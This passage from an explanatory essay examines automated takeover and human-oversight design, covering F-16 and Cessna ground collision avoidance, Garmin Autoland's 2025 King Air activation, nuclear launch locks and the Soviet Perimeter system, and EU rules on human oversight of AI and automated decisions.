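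Skoog argues that time is a better measure of "the last moment" than distance. If we ignore the time needed to roll upright, an F-16 diving at 500 knots (257 metres a second) needs about 480 metres of height to pull out of a 45-degree dive at 5 g, and about 25 metres to pull out of a 10-degree dive. To leave a margin of 1.5 seconds, the smallest Skoog's test plan allowed, the recovery must begin at about 750 metres in the steep dive and 90 in the shallow one. A fixed trigger at 750 metres would interrupt much ordinary low flying, while one at 90 metres would be far too late for the steep dive.

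### Why preventing collisions comes last

Skoog ranks the design priorities as doing no harm, not impeding the pilot, and preventing collisions, in that order. The FAA VAIL Project, which builds open-source versions for light aircraft, explains in *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* that under this ranking the system should do nothing whenever it can't be sure of helping. For example, if the software can't verify which way up the aircraft is, it shuts itself off, because a recovery based on a wrong reading could pull the aircraft into the ground.

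The system therefore won't rescue an unconscious pilot if a sensor is faulty. That is a reasonable tradeoff, because the pilot is fit to fly nearly all the time, so a faulty takeover would mostly endanger people who didn't need help.

For Auto GCAS, avoiding nuisance activations ranks above preventing collisions because pilots can turn the system off. To find out when pilots would object to a takeover, researchers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). Auto GCAS has to act within the "nuisance budget", the time between the point where a takeover stops being a nuisance and the last point where a full-strength recovery would just clear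 the ground.

The threshold therefore keeps the system from annoying a capable pilot, and flying past it is evidence that something is wrong with the pilot. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a bolder pilot than those in the tests might still be planning to pull up.

Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as a takeover approaches, so a conscious pilot can pull up first. The system also has an override, according to Defence Blog. A pilot who is awake but disoriented can use the autopilot to recover the aircraft.

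### Pilots saved, and crashes it could not prevent

On 5 May 2016, a foreign trainee with the call sign Ocho was practising combat manoeuvres in an F-16 with the Arizona Air National Guard. He rolled and pulled hard while watching his instructor's jet, and blacked out. Thuloweit reports that Ocho usually got tunnel vision first, but had no warning that day. He woke to hear the instructor saying "recover" over the radio and saw the ground coming up very fast. He began to pull up, but Auto GCAS had already started the recovery.

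No one can know whether Ocho would have saved himself. He said he was confused for one second after waking, which matters when the whole margin may be less than two seconds.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. That figure comes from AFRL's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. An earlier AFRL count, in which the latest rescue was in July 2020, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots.

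Each rescue on the list depends on a judgment about what would have happened without the system, so the absence of crashes is stronger evidence. FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16s with Auto GCAS had no ground collisions in more than eight years. Before that, such accidents caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to AFRL. Air Combat Command reports that in earlier tests the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure.

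Kevin Price, an F-16 specialist at AFRL, says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions, but only for two versions of the F-16, Blocks 40 and 50. In 2016 engineers were still working on digital cards that would let the analogue flight computers of older F-16s run it. The system does not prevent collisions between aircraft, which cause about 24% of F-16 losses. The Air Force had been losing an average of one F-16 a year in such collisions, although when Price spoke the most recent loss was in 2016. AFRL has tested a combined system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft, but it was not ready for service because it needed a fast, encrypted data link between the jets.

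Other crashes happened while the technology was still in development. In 2001 Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and the photographer Judson Brohmer died when their F-16, which did not have Auto GCAS, flew into the ground. The commander of George's old squadron said the system could have saved them. Skoog's slides list five deaths and seven accidents that the system could have prevented between the start of the project and 2009. Putting "do no harm" first was probably right for the design, but it required years of testing, and the delay also led to deaths.

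### Whether pilots trust it

Accounts differ on how pilots received Auto GCAS. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, reports "fierce resistance" from pilots to a system that had been in development since at least 1983. Skoog remembers fighter pilots as allies. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, he recalls them saying that if they had only split seconds left to react, they obviously didn't understand the situation, so "Take me out of the loop." He says convincing their superiors was harder. Both accounts may be right, since opinion had time to change over the project's roughly three decades.

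Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The lack of false alarms did most to win the pilots' trust. They also valued the system's reliability in tests, the arrows that showed when it was about to act, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their own training. But unlike ordinary squadron pilots, these test pilots had seen the system work many times, and Skoog co-wrote the study.

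Too much trust is also a risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more aggressively, and could use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can go. The researchers did not measure whether pilots do this. If they do, some of the 12 rescued pilots may have been in danger partly because they had the system.

### The same idea in a light aircraft

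Private and other non-commercial flying kills several hundred people a year in the United States. Ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26.2% of these fatal accidents and save about 110 lives a year, according to research cited in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, sponsored the paper's evaluation of a NASA system adapted for a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft.

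A Cessna can't pull 5 g or climb like a fighter, so it has to begin a straight recovery earlier. But it flies slowly enough to turn tightly, so the software tracks three escape routes, a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side. The software takes over only when the last safe route is about to become unsafe.

Hook and colleagues simulated more than 60,000 situations. The system took over in nearly 50,000 of them and avoided the ground in 98.45%. Many of the failures were at very low speed over steep mountains, where the aircraft had little power to escape.

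Researchers measured nuisance activations by replaying the recorded tracks of Cessna 172 flights around Van Nuys Airport in Los Angeles from January to April 2021. The records covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours, and none of the flights hit the ground. The software would still have taken over at least once in 34.05% of the segments, and 6,757 times in all, or about twice per flight hour.

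Most of these activations were near runways, because a landing aircraft really is heading for the ground. Pilots who practised repeated landings set off the most. The software already ignores threats inside a rectangle around each known runway, and the March flights show how much this helps:

| 2,318 flight segments, March 2021 | Runway zones on | Runway zones off |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with at least one activation | 782 (34%) | 1,386 (60%) |
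| Total activations | 1,819 | 3,482 |

The remaining rate is still far too high. The FAA-sponsored *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap*, by LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), puts the fatal accident rate for this kind of flying at 0.98 per 100,000 hours. If the system could prevent 26.2% of those accidents, it would prevent one about every 390,000 hours. At two activations an hour, the software would take over about 780,000 times for each fatal accident it prevented. If even one needless takeover in 700,000 caused a fatal crash, the system would cause more fatal accidents than it prevented. This is a real possibility, since Hook and colleagues warn that a sudden manoeuvre during take-off or landing could put the aircraft in danger.

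This estimate is probably too high. Flights around a busy training airport include far more landings per hour than average. The researchers also had to work out each aircraft's bank angle from its recorded positions, without wind data, and a few activations came from false height readings. Some others were arguably justified, such as when pilots practised emergency landings away from a runway. LeClair and colleagues tested NASA's software in a real aircraft for 61.3 hours and reported few nuisance activations. Two an hour would have meant more than 120. But their summary does not give a number, and the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

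In most of the simulated activations, the Cessna cleared the ground comfortably, which suggests that the software could often have waited longer. Hook and colleagues say that designers may need to give up some protection to reduce the nuisance to pilots. That would be worthwhile even if protection fell by a few percentage points, because annoyed pilots might switch the system off and lose its protection entirely.

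### The King Air that landed itself

Autoland lands an aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly it. The idea came from a 1999 accident in which a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. The pilots did not respond to controllers for nearly four hours before the jet crashed, killing all six people on board.

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start by itself if it detects that the pilot is incapacitated, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. Sustained use of Emergency Descent Mode, a separate Garmin feature that lowers the aircraft when cabin pressure drops, also triggers it automatically. Low pressure can make pilots pass out, so Autoland in effect treats a long emergency descent as a sign that they have. Like Auto GCAS, it infers the pilot's condition from what the aircraft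 is doing.

Once it starts, Autoland keeps the aircraft level or climbs away from nearby terrain while it selects an airport. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the choice depends on factors such as runway length, wind and rain. Autoland then flies there, makes radio calls, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. A pilot can cancel it at any point and fly by hand.

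On 20 December 2025, two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, from Aspen, Colorado, without passengers. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says that the pilots put on their oxygen masks immediately and that Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. A synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes.

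The aircraft landed safely and flew on to Oklahoma City the next day. Both pilots had been conscious and had decided to leave the system on. Early reports that they had been incapacitated were based only on Autoland's radio message.

By the definition used for other takeover devices, this began as a nuisance activation, because the pilots had responded properly to the loss of pressure. It then became more like a veto window, because for many minutes the two pilots could have stopped the system but let it carry out a plan they had not made. An F-16 pilot never has that choice, because the recovery is over too soon.

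### Should the pilots have cancelled it?

Buffalo River Aviation's chief executive, Chris Townsley, defended the decision as "conservative judgment". The aircraft was in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on it, and the crew did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. Townsley also pointed out that the pilots could not let the Garmin system keep flying and take back the rest of the job themselves. He said they watched the system throughout and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned, and he cited the rule that lets a captain depart from any regulation as far as an emergency requires.

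One objection is that Garmin and the FAA did not intend Autoland for such a crew. The flight manual supplement for the King Air limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Airliners that land automatically need two or three independent sets of key equipment. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the full standards would have put Autoland out of reach for many small aircraft. Regulators accepted lower standards because a flight whose pilots are incapacitated will probably end badly without help. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which requirements regulators relaxed.

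Whether Autoland makes a flight safer depends on whether anyone on board can fly the plane. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Autoland lands safely 99 times in 100. If the pilots are unconscious and nobody else can fly, it saves nearly everyone. But if a capable crew would land safely 999 times in 1,000, leaving Autoland on makes an accident ten times as likely.

The crew could also have been right on the same figures. Ice, mountains and an unexplained failure might have raised the risk of flying by hand above 1%. The pilots could also have passed out later, for example if their oxygen had failed. If there was a 1% chance of this after they cancelled Autoland, and nothing restarted it, cancelling would have been slightly more dangerous than leaving it on.

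A reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* raised another objection, this one about the route. The reader argued that the pilots could have turned west, where the ground falls away, and descended almost at once. According to the reader, Autoland instead held 18,000 feet for about ten minutes while it crossed the mountains with an unpressurised cabin, then took another six to descend to 10,000. The reader suggested that a crew that lets this happen while fully conscious may be incapacitated after all, by fear or bad training.

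Those timings come from one anonymous comment, and the pilots had not given their account when The Air Current published its report. If the timings are right, the criticism is serious. Descending to thicker air is the most urgent task after a loss of pressure, and a crew that knew the area might have found a faster way down than Autoland did. Their masks gave them time, but a fault in the oxygen supply would have made every extra minute at 18,000 feet more dangerous.

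The pilots also seem to have had little of the information they needed to supervise the system. The flight manual supplement describes Autoland only in outline and does not mention that it can't abandon a landing and try again, as a pilot would if a vehicle were on the runway. The Air Current could not establish whether any operator had formal training for pilots who monitor Autoland. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. They would have had to cancel Autoland to change frequency.

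This lock-out came partly from designing for passengers. Straub said that Garmin worried about "frantic passengers trying to do things they shouldn't do", so it gave them a touchscreen for talking to controllers, which kept their hands away from the flight controls and the button that disconnects the autopilot. The company thought less about what a conscious pilot would want. An obvious improvement would be to let pilots confirm that they are awake, take back the radio and choose another airport while the automatic flying continues. Controllers would then know that the crew could answer questions. Garmin would have to make this hard for a passenger to do by accident.

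Even so, a strict rule that conscious pilots must always cancel Autoland would be a mistake. The Air Current compares Autoland with the parachute that Cirrus fits to its small aircraft, which lowers the whole aircraft to the ground. Some pilots were criticised by other pilots for using the parachute when they might have been able to land normally. Cirrus now credits it with saving 270 lives, and its use has become normal. If pilots expect to be blamed for leaving Autoland on, some will cancel it when they are less fit to fly than they think. This is especially dangerous after a loss of pressure, because a lack of oxygen impairs judgment. Pilots may expect blame whatever they do, since, according to The Air Current, the King Air's pilots would almost certainly have been faulted if the landing had failed.

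The FAA said it was investigating the event and might update training and procedures. The National Transportation Safety Board said in December 2025 that it was collecting information to decide whether to investigate, according to a statement reposted in *La prima volta dell'Autoland*, a thread on an Italian aviation forum. Neither agency appears to have published any findings since. Daleo reported in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (2026) that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026, but that the King Air's was still the only recorded activation in a real emergency. Autoland has therefore not yet had to land an aircraft whose pilot was incapacitated.

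## Nuclear weapons: locks on use and launch when leaders are silent

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch. The United States has used coded locks, a hold-for-approval design, to stop anyone from using a weapon without orders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed everyone entitled to order a launch. Much of the public evidence about both comes from interviews and a few declassified documents, and the witnesses often contradict each other.

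### Always and never

Military planners want a nuclear weapon to work every time the proper authority orders it, and never otherwise. These aims conflict, because each safeguard against unauthorised use adds a way for an authorised launch to fail.

The two-person rule requires two qualified people to watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or their controls. Suppose that one officer in 10,000 would fire without orders and one in 100 would fail to fire when ordered (both figures are invented). If a launch needs two officers who decide independently, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to one in 100 million, but the chance that an ordered launch fails rises to about 2%. The real protection is smaller because one officer might persuade or threaten the other.

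A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. Some early models were electromechanical switches with a four-digit code. Their main purpose was to protect American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, where a thief, a rogue officer or an ally might try to use one. President Kennedy's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 6 June 1962) committed the government to buying such devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

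The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. The engineers had first called the locks "prescribed action links", but changed "prescribed" to "permissive" because it sounded less restrictive to the military.

### The code made of zeros

The best-known story about these locks concerns Minuteman, a long-range missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos. It comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair recounts asking Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, what he had believed about the missile's locks. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), Blair alleged that the Air Force had set the code to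 eight zeros because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unintended one. When a congressional committee asked whether this was true, the military replied that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) responded by citing the missile's manuals. The 1973 version shows a panel with eight numbered wheels, set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch on this panel but none for entering a code. In 1977 Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, installed new panels that needed a code sent with the launch order. The 1978 checklist had a step for entering this code. The Air Force's reply to Congress showed the new panel but did not mention the change.

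The 1973 manual does not quite prove Blair's claim, because "normal conditions" might not include a launch. The command's official history for 1977 is better evidence on the more important point, which is whether the code could restrain the crew. It says the change would end each launch centre's independent ability to fire by "removing the launch enable code" from the centre. Until then, the code was in the same room as the crew, so it could not stop them from launching, whatever its digits were.

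The computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) argues in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair confused PALs with "use control systems". The correction is fair, because Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO commands, while Blair described a lock on the equipment that launched Minuteman missiles from American silos. The zeros in the Minuteman code are therefore not evidence that the locks on bombs in Europe had equally obvious codes.

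Blair says the Air Force made the change in 1977 to save money. It wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer nap during a shift. Crews had been napping for years in breach of the two-person rule. Once the Air Force officially allowed it, a code held by higher authority had to replace the check that a second waking officer was meant to provide.

A lock doesn't help if the missile itself malfunctions. According to Blair, the 1962 manual warned that one kind of alarm meant about half the conditions for a launch had been met. Recalibrating the missile would prevent an accidental launch for about two hours and 40 minutes. After that, the remaining override was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. Blair says crews did this several times during the Cold War after false signs of a launch.

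### How Perimeter fits into the Soviet chain of command

Soviet weapons had no equivalent of PALs until much later. At first a separate organisation kept the warheads in storage, and the early missiles stood on duty without them. This also acted as a hold, because missile crews had no warheads to fire. From the late 1960s, missiles in silos carried their warheads, so the command system had to prevent unauthorised launches. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the system's designers aimed to make such a launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

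According to Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, the system physically cannot carry out a launch order in peacetime. If the early-warning system reports an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call that probably has to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They can agree to send a "preliminary command", which makes it possible to transmit a launch order but does not launch anything. The General Staff then waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders can then order a launch or decide not to respond.

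The preliminary command also authorises at least one reserve command post to issue the launch order if the leaders can't. The post must first confirm that nuclear explosions have occurred and that it has lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Perimeter then launches rockets that transmit the order by radio to missiles in their silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

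The leaders' silence has no effect until they send the preliminary command. After that, it counts as one of the signs that an attack has succeeded. With a train's dead-man device, silence also counts as a sign that nobody is in charge, but the device responds by stopping the train.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984. The General Staff, in a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a message containing part of the unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow, which could then act alone. The station sent the launch order to a rocket at a test site in southern Russia. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew towards Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. The test showed that the relay worked, but not who or what would decide to launch in a war. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), the "partially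 automatic" system went on combat duty in 1985.

### Did a person make the last decision?

People who worked on Soviet nuclear forces disagreed about whether Perimeter would start a nuclear war by itself, as popular accounts often say. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) collected their testimony for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, which includes General Varfolomei Korobushin's account in *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) quote another general, Andrian Danilevich, in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

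| Witness | Role | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, interviewed in 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | It existed and needed nobody to push a button. Light, radioactivity and pressure together would set it off. It was off except in a crisis. |
| Viktor Surikov, interviewed in 1993 | Missile engineer who said he and his staff designed it | The chief of the General Staff rejected the design on Korobushin's advice, and nobody built it. |
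| Danilevich | Retired general | The Soviets explored such systems but stopped because they were "too dangerous and unreliable". |

Surikov contradicts Korobushin and names him as the man who stopped the project. I find Surikov more believable, since engineers have little reason to invent the rejection of their own work. But several other interviewees agreed with Korobushin that the trigger was in place for use in a crisis, so the testimony is inconclusive.

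Podvig cites Soviet documents, separate from these interviews, that describe a 1980s proposal to switch on an automatic mode during a period of threat and warn the adversary about it. The proposal did not win enough support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way. Podvig concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before a launch.

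A 2009 Daily Kos account describes three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground near Moscow. They had the power to launch if they confirmed that the system was on, that they had lost contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. According to a Wired passage that Gizmodo reproduced, the person on duty might be a senior minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

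Perimeter therefore probably had a human crew, and the fully automatic "Dead Hand" was probably a plan the Soviet leaders rejected. With a crew, the last step was a hold, because nothing would happen if the officers refused. But nobody outside the system knows how free they were to refuse. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest was automatic, which suggests the team had little to decide. Officers who followed a checklist without question would add almost no judgment beyond the sensor readings.

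There is a little evidence that Soviet crews questioned their orders. In the mid-1970s, according to Podvig, a malfunction sent about 30 missile force command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the mistake. But an order to go on alert is less urgent than a checklist for retaliation, and those crews still had working communications, whereas a Perimeter crew would be deciding because it could not reach anyone.

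### The case for a machine that lets leaders wait

After the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. Leaders who feared losing the power to retaliate might have launched because of a faulty radar or a flock of geese. Thompson (2009), who interviewed people involved with Perimeter for Wired, reports that leaders could instead switch the system on and wait, and it would stand down if the warning was false. Explosions on Soviet soil are also much easier to confirm than distant launches. Zheleznyakov, one of the people Thompson interviewed, said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads", according to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*.

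An F-16's automatic recovery saves the pilot when it acts. A retaliatory strike saves hardly anyone, because the attack has already happened, so the left side of the formula for a takeover device, the loss that the takeover prevents, is close to zero. A mistaken strike could also start the war. Perimeter can therefore be worth having only if it deters an attack or calms the leaders beforehand. The Soviet Union kept it secret, and it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it, so the argument for Perimeter depends on the calming effect.

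Suppose, again with invented figures, that Soviet leaders in a crisis would launch on a false alarm 5% of the time without Perimeter and 1% of the time with it. Switching it on then reduces the danger if its own chance of a mistaken launch is below 4%. If the leaders would have waited anyway, any chance of a mistaken launch by Perimeter increases the danger.

Accounts differ on whether Soviet leaders would have waited out an attack before retaliating. Podvig says the Soviet Union considered launching on warning in the late 1960s but chose to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. Its radars could not detect missiles early enough for launch on warning to be practical. Korobushin said the main aim was to launch as soon as the system detected an attack, and that a decision could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Perimeter would have been more useful if Korobushin was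 right, because leaders would have been more tempted to fire early. Even on Podvig's account, they needed some way to retaliate if Moscow was destroyed.

The main objection is that a false reading could lead to an irreversible launch. Requiring several signs at once helps if they are unlikely to be wrong together. If sensors falsely reported explosions in one crisis in 1,000 and communications independently failed in one in 100, both would happen in one crisis in 100,000. But a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, perhaps from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could both trigger the sensors and cut off the leadership. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single explosion, because they might have judged it accidental. A crew that could not reach anyone would have more trouble telling one explosion from the start of a larger attack.

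Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis. Keeping Perimeter off in peacetime greatly reduces the time in which it could go wrong, but it would still be on when explosions and broken communications are most likely.

Blair says that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions were nearly the same, but the American arrangement relied less on automatic equipment and gave the authority to more people.

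### What Petrov added

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several missile launches from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at its command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The equipment checks had found no fault, but the visual picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov also knew that the system was new and unreliable, and thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles. An investigation later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

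Petrov contributed knowledge that the software didn't have, but the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war goes too far. Podvig points out that the alarm had probably already reached the General Staff automatically, that others would likely have recognised the error, and that the worst immediate result would have been a preliminary command. In January 1978, a radar unit's commander ran a training program without telling headquarters, and the computer reported a missile attack from China. Headquarters cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

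One correct judgment can't show how often officers in Petrov's position would be right. Cases that went well are also hard to learn from, because a failure might have left nobody to study it. Petrov doubted the system partly because of its poor record, so an officer with a more reliable system would have less reason to doubt it. The Patriot crews, who were trained to trust their computer, fired on friendly aircraft.

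### Promises to keep a human in control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act that Congress passed in December 2024 made it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

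The US–China statement would rule out a fully automatic Dead Hand, but probably not Perimeter with officers in the bunker, since a person would still decide. It also sets no minimum for how much time or information that person must have. The American review goes further by covering the information given to a president, who may still have only minutes to judge it.

Russia published a revised nuclear doctrine three days after the US–China statement. The 2020 version already allowed nuclear use if Russia had reliable data that ballistic missiles were heading for it or its allies. The 2024 revision added a massive launch of "air and space attack means". Podvig reads this as clearly allowing a launch based only on early-warning data. But he thinks Russia may mainly want to keep attackers uncertain, and that its basic procedures have probably not changed since Soviet times. If Russia launched on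 warning, a person could still give the order, but would have to do so before any explosion confirmed the attack.

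## What the law requires and who answers for the outcome

The governments that promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons did not set out what those humans must be able to do. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what human overseers must be able to do with systems the Act classes as "high-risk", such as AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or serves as a safety component in certain products. The Act exempts military systems, so it would not apply to a weapon like Patriot.

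### What Article 14 requires

Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and the people it puts in charge must be able to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

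| The person in charge must be able to | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|
| understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | how much the person must understand |
| stay aware of automation bias | whether awareness has to change any decisions |
| interpret the output correctly | how often the person may be wrong |
| decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | how much time the person must have |
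| interrupt the system with a stop button or similar, so that it halts in a safe state | what the system does if nobody intervenes |

Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these protections, since training did not protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. The stop function is easier to enforce, because an engineer can press the button and see whether the system reaches a safe state.

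Article 14 requires a person to approve each decision only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly accepts one false match in five, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in 25. The real benefit is smaller because two people comparing the same blurred photographs will often make the same mistake.

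The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do some of the most harm in these areas, because it can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). The paper also describes draft Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These would not let a company take a system out of that class by adding a person who cannot overturn its output.

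The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as biometrics and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product safety law. AI in machinery moves to separate machinery rules, which must contain equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament passed the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

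Systems already on the market also get a grace period. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Most AI products change often, so many exemptions may be short. But the rule could discourage a provider from redesigning a poor oversight screen if the new design would bring the whole system under the Act.

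### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

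An obvious way around the word "solely" is to have an employee sign off whatever the machine produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this involving two companies in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked what SCHUFA held on her, it gave her the score and outlined how it calculated such scores, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

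The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions. The lender couldn't explain the score either, because it did not have the information.

The Court of Justice closed the gap by holding that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court as saying that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on how much it determines the result in practice, even if a bank employee formally decides on the loan. By Douer and Meyer's measure, an employee who refuses nearly everyone with a low score contributes almost nothing to those refusals.

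The test is hard to apply in some cases. A lender that refuses 99% of low scorers clearly draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 70% might not. The ruling does not forbid relying heavily on a score, which can be sensible, but Article 22's conditions and safeguards then apply.

Human intervention may not improve the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which showing people an algorithm's score did not make their decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity. The EDPS recommends that deployers presume a process is automated when operators rely heavily on the system's advice, and design the oversight accordingly.

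Article 22 may change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that an early draft by the member states dropped a proposal that would have weakened the article. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package of changes in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and still have to negotiate with Parliament.

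### Rules that let the machine prevail

Road traffic law permits some vehicle systems that the driver cannot override. Two international conventions require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times, which led to concern in Europe that the conventions might prevent automated driving. *Controlling Humans and Machines* (Smith, 2016) explains how countries amended one of them. Under the amendment, a driver counts as able to control the car if they can override or switch off the systems that influence how it drives, but a system that complies with international vehicle regulations does not have to allow this.

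The exception makes sense for devices meant to restrain the driver, because a speed limiter that the driver can switch off restrains only drivers who already want to obey the limit. But the device will sometimes be wrong. Smith cites an Ontario trucker who argued in court that a compulsory speed limiter put him in physical danger in some situations. The court accepted this in 2015 and still upheld the law as reasonable. Regulators who approve such a device in effect replace the driver's judgment with their own, which can draw on many thousands of journeys but not on what a particular driver sees at the time.

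Article 14 starts from the opposite position by requiring that the person in charge be able to override the output "in any particular situation". The qualification "appropriate and proportionate" probably allows some hard stops, but a cautious provider might read the rule as a reason to let users dismiss every block.

Campaigners want "meaningful human control" over attacks, and Smith similarly worries that a strong preference for human authority could hinder the use of machines that restrain people, such as software that stops a soldier from firing at a hospital. Under Smith's reading of the phrase, an informed human decision is necessary for an attack but need not be sufficient, so a person and a machine could each hold a veto. However, a machine with a veto could leave a soldier defenceless if it failed to recognise a threat.

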